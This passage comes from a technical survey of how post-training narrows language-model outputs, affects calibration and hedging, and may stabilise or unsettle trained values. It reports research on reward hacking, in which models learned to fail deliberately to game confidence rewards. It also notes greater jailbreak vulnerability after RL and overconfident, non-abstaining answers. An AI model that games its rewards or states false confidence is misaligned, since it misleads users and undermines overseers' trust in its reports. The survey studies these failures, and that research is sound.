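If training had also eliminated one of the two methods, overall diversity would have fallen from 0.325 to zero and diversity among correct answers from 0.10 to zero. True narrowing would then account for 31% of the loss, which looks modest for a model that has lost one of its two methods.

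Karouzos and colleagues made this split on tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured diversity among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The fourth column is the fall in the correct-only average divided by the fall in the overall average. The last column is the share of true narrowing stated in the paper's text.

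| Task | All responses | Correct responses only | True narrowing, from the averages | As stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

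On IFEval, a response is correct if it meets stated conditions, such as a word limit, so many different responses can be correct. Nearly all of the variety lost on this benchmark is variety among correct responses. On HumanEval, almost all of the base model's programs were wrong, so nearly all of the loss comes from removing errors.

The MBPP figures are inconsistent. The stated 38% equals the share the averages attribute to removed errors, so the text may have swapped the two shares. (The Think model's averages give 65%.) A different way of averaging might also account for part of the gap, because the base model's correct-only score covers only the problems it solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones. Either way, the MBPP results only weakly support the idea that variety lost on programming tasks is mostly harmless.

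True narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were each right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as varied.

### Contested questions

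Some questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, have no wrong answers to filter out. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on such topics using PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversies from people in 75 countries. Both finished models' answers had 78% less semantic diversity than the base model's. An automatic judge chose their answers over the base model's more than 90% of the time, so users may well like them.

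But part of the 78% fall in semantic diversity may come from the chat model rambling and drifting off the subject less than the base model, which would lower the score without removing any viewpoints.

The study's contradiction measure comes closer to opinion. For each pair of responses, a classifier estimates the probability that a sentence in one entails the sentence at the same position in the other, and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is

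$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \text{average}\big(P_{\text{entail}} - P_{\text{contradict}}\big)$$

A score near 0 means that the responses all imply one another, and a score above 1 means that contradiction exceeds agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09. The finished Think model scored 1.04, with contradiction ahead by 4 percentage points, and the finished Instruct model scored 0.95, with agreement ahead by 5 points.

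The Think model therefore still gives incompatible answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, although its answers have become much more alike. It may be arguing for different sides, or it may be getting facts wrong, such as dating a law to 1994 in one answer and 1996 in another. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a range of stances from incoherence, or identify which perspectives have gone. They interpret the Instruct score as a loss of differing stances, but this is also shaky because 0.95 is close to neutral.

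Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, directly classified models' stances as supporting, neutral or opposed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on 550 questions derived from PRISM, and found that SFT largely set the stances while standard preference training rarely changed them. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly very early in training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca shifted it toward support instead. The researchers attribute the neutrality to the habits of GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat answers. The model seems to have inherited a narrower range of opinion from that data, which extends the case that most variety is lost during SFT to two more model families.

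All of these tests use neutral prompts, so they measure a model's default output. A model that favours one view by default may still be able to produce arguments for the other when prompted. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this ability separately from the default. They trained models to choose the same side every time in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, such as one that favours the group and one that favours the individual. They used SFT on three models, and preference training or RLHF on two of them.

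With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposing side when explicitly told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the view it was told to take. Further training on only that identification task restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default preference for the trained side mostly unchanged.

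The experiment shows that one-sided training can damage both a model's default behavior and its ability to argue for unpopular views, and that a developer can repair that ability without changing the default behavior. It doesn't establish that chat models have lost the ability, because real post-training mixes many aims and is rarely this one-sided.

### Similarity between companies' models

If several companies train on text from the same few teacher models, their own models could become similar to one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o,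 which come from companies on different continents, had an average similarity of 0.81 and shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but they didn't test either. They measured only finished models, so their results don't show when in training the similarity arose.

The similarity between responses to unrelated requests (0.1 to 0.2) is also too low a baseline for these numbers, because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found that answers to the same request scored about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. The lower similarities between companies' models are therefore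 close to what different ideas would produce.

Some excess similarity remains. In one of the original tests, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the reanalysis, 20% or 32% of pairs with different ideas were above that threshold, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The models' answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the original answers by content, they found that 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. The two-cluster description was therefore inaccurate, but the answers still had little variety.

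People may favour rivers too, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, but nobody has collected a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

They also tested whether a different prompt could bring out more variety in 15 newer models. Asking for an unusual metaphor, or telling the model to avoid what other models would write, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Some alternatives evidently survive post-training, and a prompt can make them more common, but these results don't show that a prompt can restore the base model's full range.

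## Does a model with less varied outputs still show when it is unsure?

A model that answers a question the same way sixteen times in a row looks sure of itself. After training that narrows its output, the agreement may only mean that the model always gives its best guess, however weak that guess is. But a model can show doubt in other ways too, and training affects them differently:

- **Sample spread** is how much repeated answers to the same question disagree.
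- **Token probabilities** are the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote.
- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.
- **Hedging words**, such as "perhaps" or "wait", appear in the course of its reasoning.

A fall in entropy usually affects both the spread of a model's samples and its token probabilities, because both come directly from its output distribution. Stated confidence and hedging words are part of the text, so a model can still express doubt when its entropy is low. For example, it can write "I'm 60% sure" while giving each token a probability of 99.9%.

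### Measuring whether confidence is right

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

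Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, and gets 30 right in each group. The gap is 0.3 for the more confident answers and zero for the others, so the ECE is 0.15.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence isn't useful. If it is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer, its ECE is zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every correct answer has higher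 confidence than every wrong one.

The Brier score is the average of $(q-z)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reporting gives the best expected score.

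### Why an accuracy reward removes disagreement

Suppose a model is given many questions that look alike to it, each with two plausible answers. One answer is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. If the model samples the answers in those proportions, its accuracy is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, compared with 70% if it always gives the more likely answer.

If the model gives the stronger answer with probability $s$, its accuracy is $0.3 + 0.4s$, which is highest at $s = 1$. Rewarding accuracy therefore pushes the model toward giving that answer every time. In every row of the table except the last, confidence in an answer is the share of samples that agree with it.

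| Behaviour | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion | 58% | 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always gives the stronger answer | 70% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always gives the stronger answer and states 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

The trained model looks certain, although its evidence hasn't changed. The example is also a better explanation of the overconfidence Ma and colleagues measured than their claim that every optimal policy keeps only one response.

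An entropy bonus can bring back some disagreement among samples, but the amount then depends on the bonus coefficient as well as on the evidence. The optimal policy splits its samples 70/30 on these questions only if the coefficient is 0.47. On questions where the evidence is 90/10, a matching split requires a coefficient of 0.36, so no single value calibrates the spread of samples on both kinds of question.

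### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin and colleagues tested calibration by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0 (plain GRPO), 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient speeds up entropy collapse, and the positive ones counteract it. They compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities. Plain GRPO raised the probabilities of both kinds and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was strongest at −0.001 and weakened as the coefficient increased, matching the order of entropy collapse.

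Part of this result is true almost by definition, because the average log-probability of a model's sampled tokens is minus its entropy. A model with lower entropy therefore gives its own responses higher probabilities on average. The narrower gap between correct and wrong responses is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities have stopped distinguishing them. If correct responses average 0.2 nats of surprise per token and wrong ones 0.4, and training cuts both to a tenth, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 nats while the ranking of responses stays the same. Jin and colleagues show the distributions but don't report ECE or AUROC.

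Ma and colleagues report those measures for Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO training on mathematics. Averaged over five benchmarks, the AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so they kept most of their ranking information. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Yet ECE across the five benchmarks fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

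Ma and colleagues measure overconfidence with a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, so they probably averaged over only the answers in those bins. If so, the model was overconfident on fewer answers, but by a wider margin on those.

Stated confidence shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA) and another on mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the result before and then after ordinary reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward.

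| Study and training task | Accuracy on that task | ECE on that task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

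ECE improved on the training task in all four cases and got worse on other tasks in all three cases where it was measured there. Reinforcement learning therefore does harm calibration, as is commonly said, but mainly outside the training domain, where accuracy changed little.

After training on HotpotQA, Damani's model had a lower calibration error on that task because it made fewer mistakes, but its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures.

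### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Their reasoning is that confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Making correct answers more likely therefore raises average confidence, when good calibration requires lowering it. In their derivation, the alignment between the two gradients is

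$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $c$ is the average confidence, $R$ is correctness and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to each response. The covariance is positive by assumption, and the derivative is positive for an overconfident model, so the alignment is negative.

The derivation holds accuracy fixed when calculating the calibration gradient, even though the other gradient changes accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its confidence is 95% in the right ones and 85% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones, accuracy rises by 1 point and average confidence by 0.1, so the gap shrinks to 39.1 points. In this setting, with a squared-error loss, the alignment between the two gradients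 is never negative if the change in accuracy is included, because confidence can't differ by more than 100 points between right and wrong answers.

That removes the proof that accuracy and confidence must conflict, but they could still conflict in practice. A developer who combines them in one reward trains both with the same noisy signal, so the model could lose some accuracy.

### What happens to hedging words

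Hedging words contribute to a model's reasoning as well as showing the reader that it is unsure. When a model writes "Wait, is that correct?", it often goes back and checks a step. A training method that removes such words could therefore make the model worse at solving problems.

Self-distillation, which trains a model to match what it would write with extra information, may reduce how often the model shows that it is unsure. A model with the solution already in its prompt has little uncertainty to express. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of having the solution in the prompt. They counted ten markers of uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check", in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to 100 mathematics problems that it solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time.

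| What the prompt added to the problem | Score | Length in tokens | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, the model wrote about a twentieth as many hedging words, mostly because its responses were a seventh as long. The rate of hedging words also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

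Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, written either without help (unguided) or with the full solution in view (guided). Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unguided responses and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On the easier MATH500, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5% respectively. Every training example had the right answer, so the damage came from how the model had reached it. The guided responses skipped the search for a solution, and the fine-tuned model imitated this confident style on problems whose solutions it didn't have.

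However, the guided responses were also shorter, about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000. The model might have done worse just because it had learned to produce shorter reasoning. To test the role of the markers more directly, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on them. Whenever a response contained one of the ten words, the algorithm gave that token an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even if the answer was correct. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation.

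This is good evidence that discouraging the words does harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from expressing less doubt or from checking less. A model that avoids "wait" and "check" also loses its usual ways of starting to recheck its work, and its responses still got shorter.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change, adding doubt. They took failed solutions from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway and let the models continue. Inserting a short doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to a correct answer in about 15% of cases, although the phrase didn't identify the mistake. Without it, continuations that started 90% of the way through a solution almost never reached a correct answer.

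The paper's explanation is that doubt can't affect later reasoning until the model writes it down. That claim is too strong, because a transformer can use its internal activations from earlier positions when it generates later tokens. Writing the doubt down may simply make the model much more likely to check its reasoning.

Hedging words don't reliably warn a reader that a model has made a mistake. In four reasoning models, an automatic judge found that only 16% to 37% of unprompted self-corrections occurred when the reasoning had gone wrong. The average was 24%, so someone who treated every "wait" as a sign of error would be wrong about three times in four. Self-correction can still help, because an unnecessary check uses only some extra tokens, while an undetected mistake ruins the answer.

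### When hedging rises, and when losing it does no harm

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce hedging. Ordinary GRPO increased the number of hedging markers in the same DeepSeek model and raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, while self-distillation with full solutions reduced the markers and cut accuracy by about 40%. GRPO also increased hedging sharply in Qwen3-8B when its reasoning mode was off and its initial answers were short. With that mode on, the model started with more hedging, and GRPO reduced it while accuracy on the AIME and AMC competition problems stayed largely stable, so some of that hedging was evidently redundant.

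Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation produced shorter, more accurate responses to chemistry questions than GRPO, with fewer hedging words. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the range of tasks. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same six types. A model can learn a routine for each type and apply it without hedging. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems come from elsewhere.

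They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores, and responses became up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unfamiliar problems, however, self-distillation hurt performance more when the training set was smaller. Narrow practice therefore explains why a model can lose its hedging and still do well on familiar tasks. The chemistry results don't show whether the model would do well on a seventh type of question.

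Fewer hedging words don't necessarily mean that a model has become worse at predicting its own success. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models during self-distillation to predict whether each of their answers would be right. On science questions, 75.3% of the answers that the model predicted would be right were wrong early in training, compared with 34.2% by the end. Much of this drop could come from higher accuracy alone, since even a model that always predicted success would be wrong less often as its answers improved.

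Zhang and colleagues then gave double weight to responses whose outcome contradicted the prediction, which lowered the final figure to 23.9%. Giving extra weight to random responses left the figure at 33.3%, but giving extra weight to all failures lowered it to 25.0%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from emphasizing failures, whatever the model predicted.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can train stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer, then some analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$, and receives

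$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. In the example above, the stronger answer earns 0.49 with an honest confidence of 70%, but 0.40 with a confidence of 100%. The weaker answer earns 0.09 at best. The reward is therefore highest when the model always gives its best answer and is honest about its chances.

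The balance between the two parts matters. With the Brier term alone, a model could answer wrongly on purpose, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are open to this trick. If $k$ is the weight on the Brier term, honest effort earns

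$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

and deliberate failure earns zero. For $k$ up to 1, trying to be right never does worse. With $k = 2$, an honest attempt with a 30% chance earns −0.12, so the model does better by giving up. A logarithmic score has the same flaw. With equal weights on correctness and the log score, deliberate failure pays whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues found that models did learn to game some of these rewards on ordinary datasets.

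RLCR worked well on its training tasks. Damani's team used a version of HotpotQA with one or both of the relevant passages removed from two thirds of the questions. ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on accuracy alone, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26. On tasks that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, ECE was much better than before, at 0.21 compared with 0.46, but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

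A training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict random yes-or-no outcomes, rewarding the log-probability they had assigned to the observed result. With GRPO, the predictions became far too extreme because the algorithm normalizes rewards by the standard deviation within each group.

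For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of a group's predictions are 70% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% predictions score 0.25 higher, and if it doesn't, they score 1.10 lower. On average they score 0.15 lower, as they should. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 90% predictions then score higher 70% of the time and lower by the same amount 30% of the time, so training favours them.

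In a test on real gene-editing experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the ECE was 0.04, and the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no predictions was nearly identical. The overconfidence in this setting therefore came from that division. This result doesn't explain what happens under a plain accuracy reward, which doesn't score confidence.

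### Separate training for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues propose giving answers and confidence separate rewards. In their method, DCPO, only correctness affects the reasoning and answer tokens, and only a confidence reward affects the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the confidence is a blend of the response's own correctness and the accuracy of its whole group of rollouts, which is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong label. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B did as follows:

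| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues describe RLCR as giving up accuracy for better calibration, and it did score 7 points below GRPO on AIME 2024. But when they tested GRPO without asking for a confidence, it averaged 60.4%. Having to state a confidence at all seems to account for much of the average difference. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy, so the loss probably depends on the model and the training setup.

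Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward has a theoretical weakness because it uses the absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group's responses are right and the blend gives equal weight to both parts. The target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which it has written gets the highest expected reward by stating 85% confidence, although its response has a 70% chance of being right. DCPO's good results suggest that this bias is small in practice or that other errors offset it.

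Models also use only a few confidence values, which is harder to fix. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still used only a few high values. It got 39.1% fewer problems right on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

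As with rare solutions, training can hardly reward a confidence value that the model almost never states. Suppose the true chance that an answer is correct is 40%, and the model states 95% almost every time and 40% once in a thousand. The gradient toward 40% is then about 250 times weaker than it would be if the model stated each value half the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. They use equal numbers of examples for every target value, and train the model to reproduce the reasoning only when the answer is right. Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, and raised accuracy slightly.

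They also say that RLCR on its own doesn't teach a model to separate right answers from wrong ones, because AUROC stayed flat during training. But in their test results, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 before RLCR to 0.82 after it.

Another solution is to stop sampling the number. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, for high and low confidence, and use the relative probability of the high one as the confidence:

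$$c = \frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{high}) + \pi(\text{low})}$$

This value can be any number between 0 and 1. It changes smoothly with the network's weights, so a developer can train it by ordinary regression instead of waiting for the model to sample a better number.

Fan and colleagues found that a model trained with plain GRPO had more information about whether its answers were right than its stated confidence showed. In mathematics, that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.775. When they replaced the sampled number with the average of all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, AUROC rose to 0.864 without retraining. ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192. The model could rank its answers quite well, but its confidence was still too high.

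### Declining to answer

Some questions have no good answer because they leave out information or rest on a false premise. An accuracy reward discourages a model from saying so. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning models are trained on most. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

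*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still don't decline to answer the unsolvable ones. A developer may therefore be able to improve abstention by teaching the model to use this distinction when it responds.

Penalizing wrong answers can encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme from earlier work in which a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.2 and the model should abstain. With $t = 0.5$, the same guess has an expected score of 0.4.

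Calibrated confidence lets a user choose later how confident a model must be before it answers. When Fan's model answered only the half of the mathematics problems it was most confident about, it got 98.6% right, compared with 92.7% for GRPO. In programming, the figures were 88.5% and 79.7%. All of these problems had answers, so these results don't show that a model will notice when a question has none. Damani's HotpotQA questions with missing passages come closer to testing that.

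### Which signals fall together

As a model's entropy falls, its samples vary less and its token probabilities rise. An accuracy reward encourages both changes whenever one answer is right more often than the others. Stated confidence is the easiest signal of uncertainty to train separately. For example, RLCR rewards a model for always giving its best answer but also makes its stated confidence more accurate.

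Stated confidence doesn't depend much on written doubt either. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on accuracy alone to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The training reward therefore affected calibration far more than writing the analysis did.

Hedging can rise under GRPO and fall under self-distillation, and its main proven benefit is that it prompts checks. Token probabilities remain somewhat useful for ranking answers even after they become too high to trust as estimates of correctness. Variation among samples is the hardest signal to preserve, because when the model is unsure, every sample that differs from its best guess lowers its expected accuracy.

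## Do trained values stay stable when a model keeps learning from itself?

"Values" here means tendencies that researchers can count in a model's answers, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or which side it takes on immigration. It doesn't mean goals hidden inside the network. Bhatia and colleagues write a model's value on a topic $T$ as its average stance:

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]_{s \,\in\, \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

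Here $x$ is a question on the topic, $y$ is a response sampled from the model, and $p(s \mid x, y, T)$ is the probability a judge model assigns to stance $s$. With five responses to each of 50 questions, a result of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on immigration means the answers are mostly neutral, with more support than opposition.

A loss of viewpoints or expressions of doubt alone doesn't show that a model's values have become unstable. A model that goes from 60% support for a position to 100% has lost variety but still leans the same way. A model's values can also reverse without any loss of variety, as when it goes from 100% support to 100% opposition.

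### Where the starting values come from

A model that learns from itself starts with the values its earlier training produced. Bhatia's team found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models get their stances largely from supervised fine-tuning.

Preference training usually changes stances less than SFT does, because the two responses in a typical pair differ in style but take the same stance. The paper describes the drift as "minimal to no", which understates its results. On one popular preference dataset, support on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and by 27 points with SimPO, which trains directly on the pairs. For comparison, SFT on WildChat moved the small Llama model 38 points toward neutrality on immigration.

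Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing response, and always marked the same side as better. When they marked the supportive side as better, DPO, another method that trains directly on pairs, raised support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15 points, and PPO did not raise it.

The researchers attribute the PPO result to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. PPO is also the only one of the three methods in which the model learns from its own samples, so the result might suggest that self-generated data protects values. However, a lack of supportive samples can't explain the result, because the model was already giving many supportive answers.

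Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in commercial models. It compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only and released versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests and cheating on a programming task. Later training, including reinforcement learning, evidently left these tendencies close to where SFT put them. That is reassuring about one company's training, but some of that later training may help hold the tendencies in place.

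### The argument that narrowing fixes values

The case for stability runs as follows:

1. When a model learns from its own samples, training can directly reward only behaviour that the model samples.
2. A narrowed model nearly always samples its usual behaviour.
3. Alternatives to that behaviour therefore rarely get reinforced.
4. Learning from its own samples also changes the model little overall, so training on one task rarely disturbs its behaviour on others.

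If all four hold, the model's values should stay where they are. This would apply to bad values as much as to good ones.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time. Only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a non-refusal, and a group of eight equally rewarded refusals has no effect under GRPO. But the rarity of compliance protects the refusal only while the reward doesn't favour compliance. If a helpfulness reward scored compliance higher, a single compliant answer among seven refusals would get an advantage of 2.65.

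Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give evidence in *RL's Razor* that a model changes little when it learns from itself. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, under dozens of settings. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier skills on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more.

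How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the original model, and training a model on its own samples is one way to do that.

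Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one. The ordinary gradient doesn't end exactly there. In the earlier example, with correct answers at 70% and 10% and a wrong one at 20%, the closest accurate policy keeps the 7-to-1 ratio between the correct answers, but the ordinary gradient stretched it to about 31 to 1. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary gradient still stayed close to the starting policy. When accuracy reached 99%, it was 0.24 nats away, compared with 0.18 for the natural gradient. A model fine-tuned to give the *rare* correct answer 99% of the time would be 2.24 nats away.

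None of the six benchmarks measures refusals or political stances, so applying the result to values requires a further assumption. More direct evidence is mixed. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention as a side effect of RLVR and greater vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) as a risk. Both papers could be right, since a model may keep refusing direct harmful requests while becoming easier to jailbreak.

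### The argument that self-training unsettles values

The opposing case also has four steps:

1. A model that learns only from itself has no outside data to correct its errors.
2. Each round of training may push its behaviour slightly in one direction.
3. The next round starts from the changed model, so the pushes add up.
4. Safeguards that the training rarely calls on get no reinforcement, while updates for other tasks keep changing the weights they depend on.

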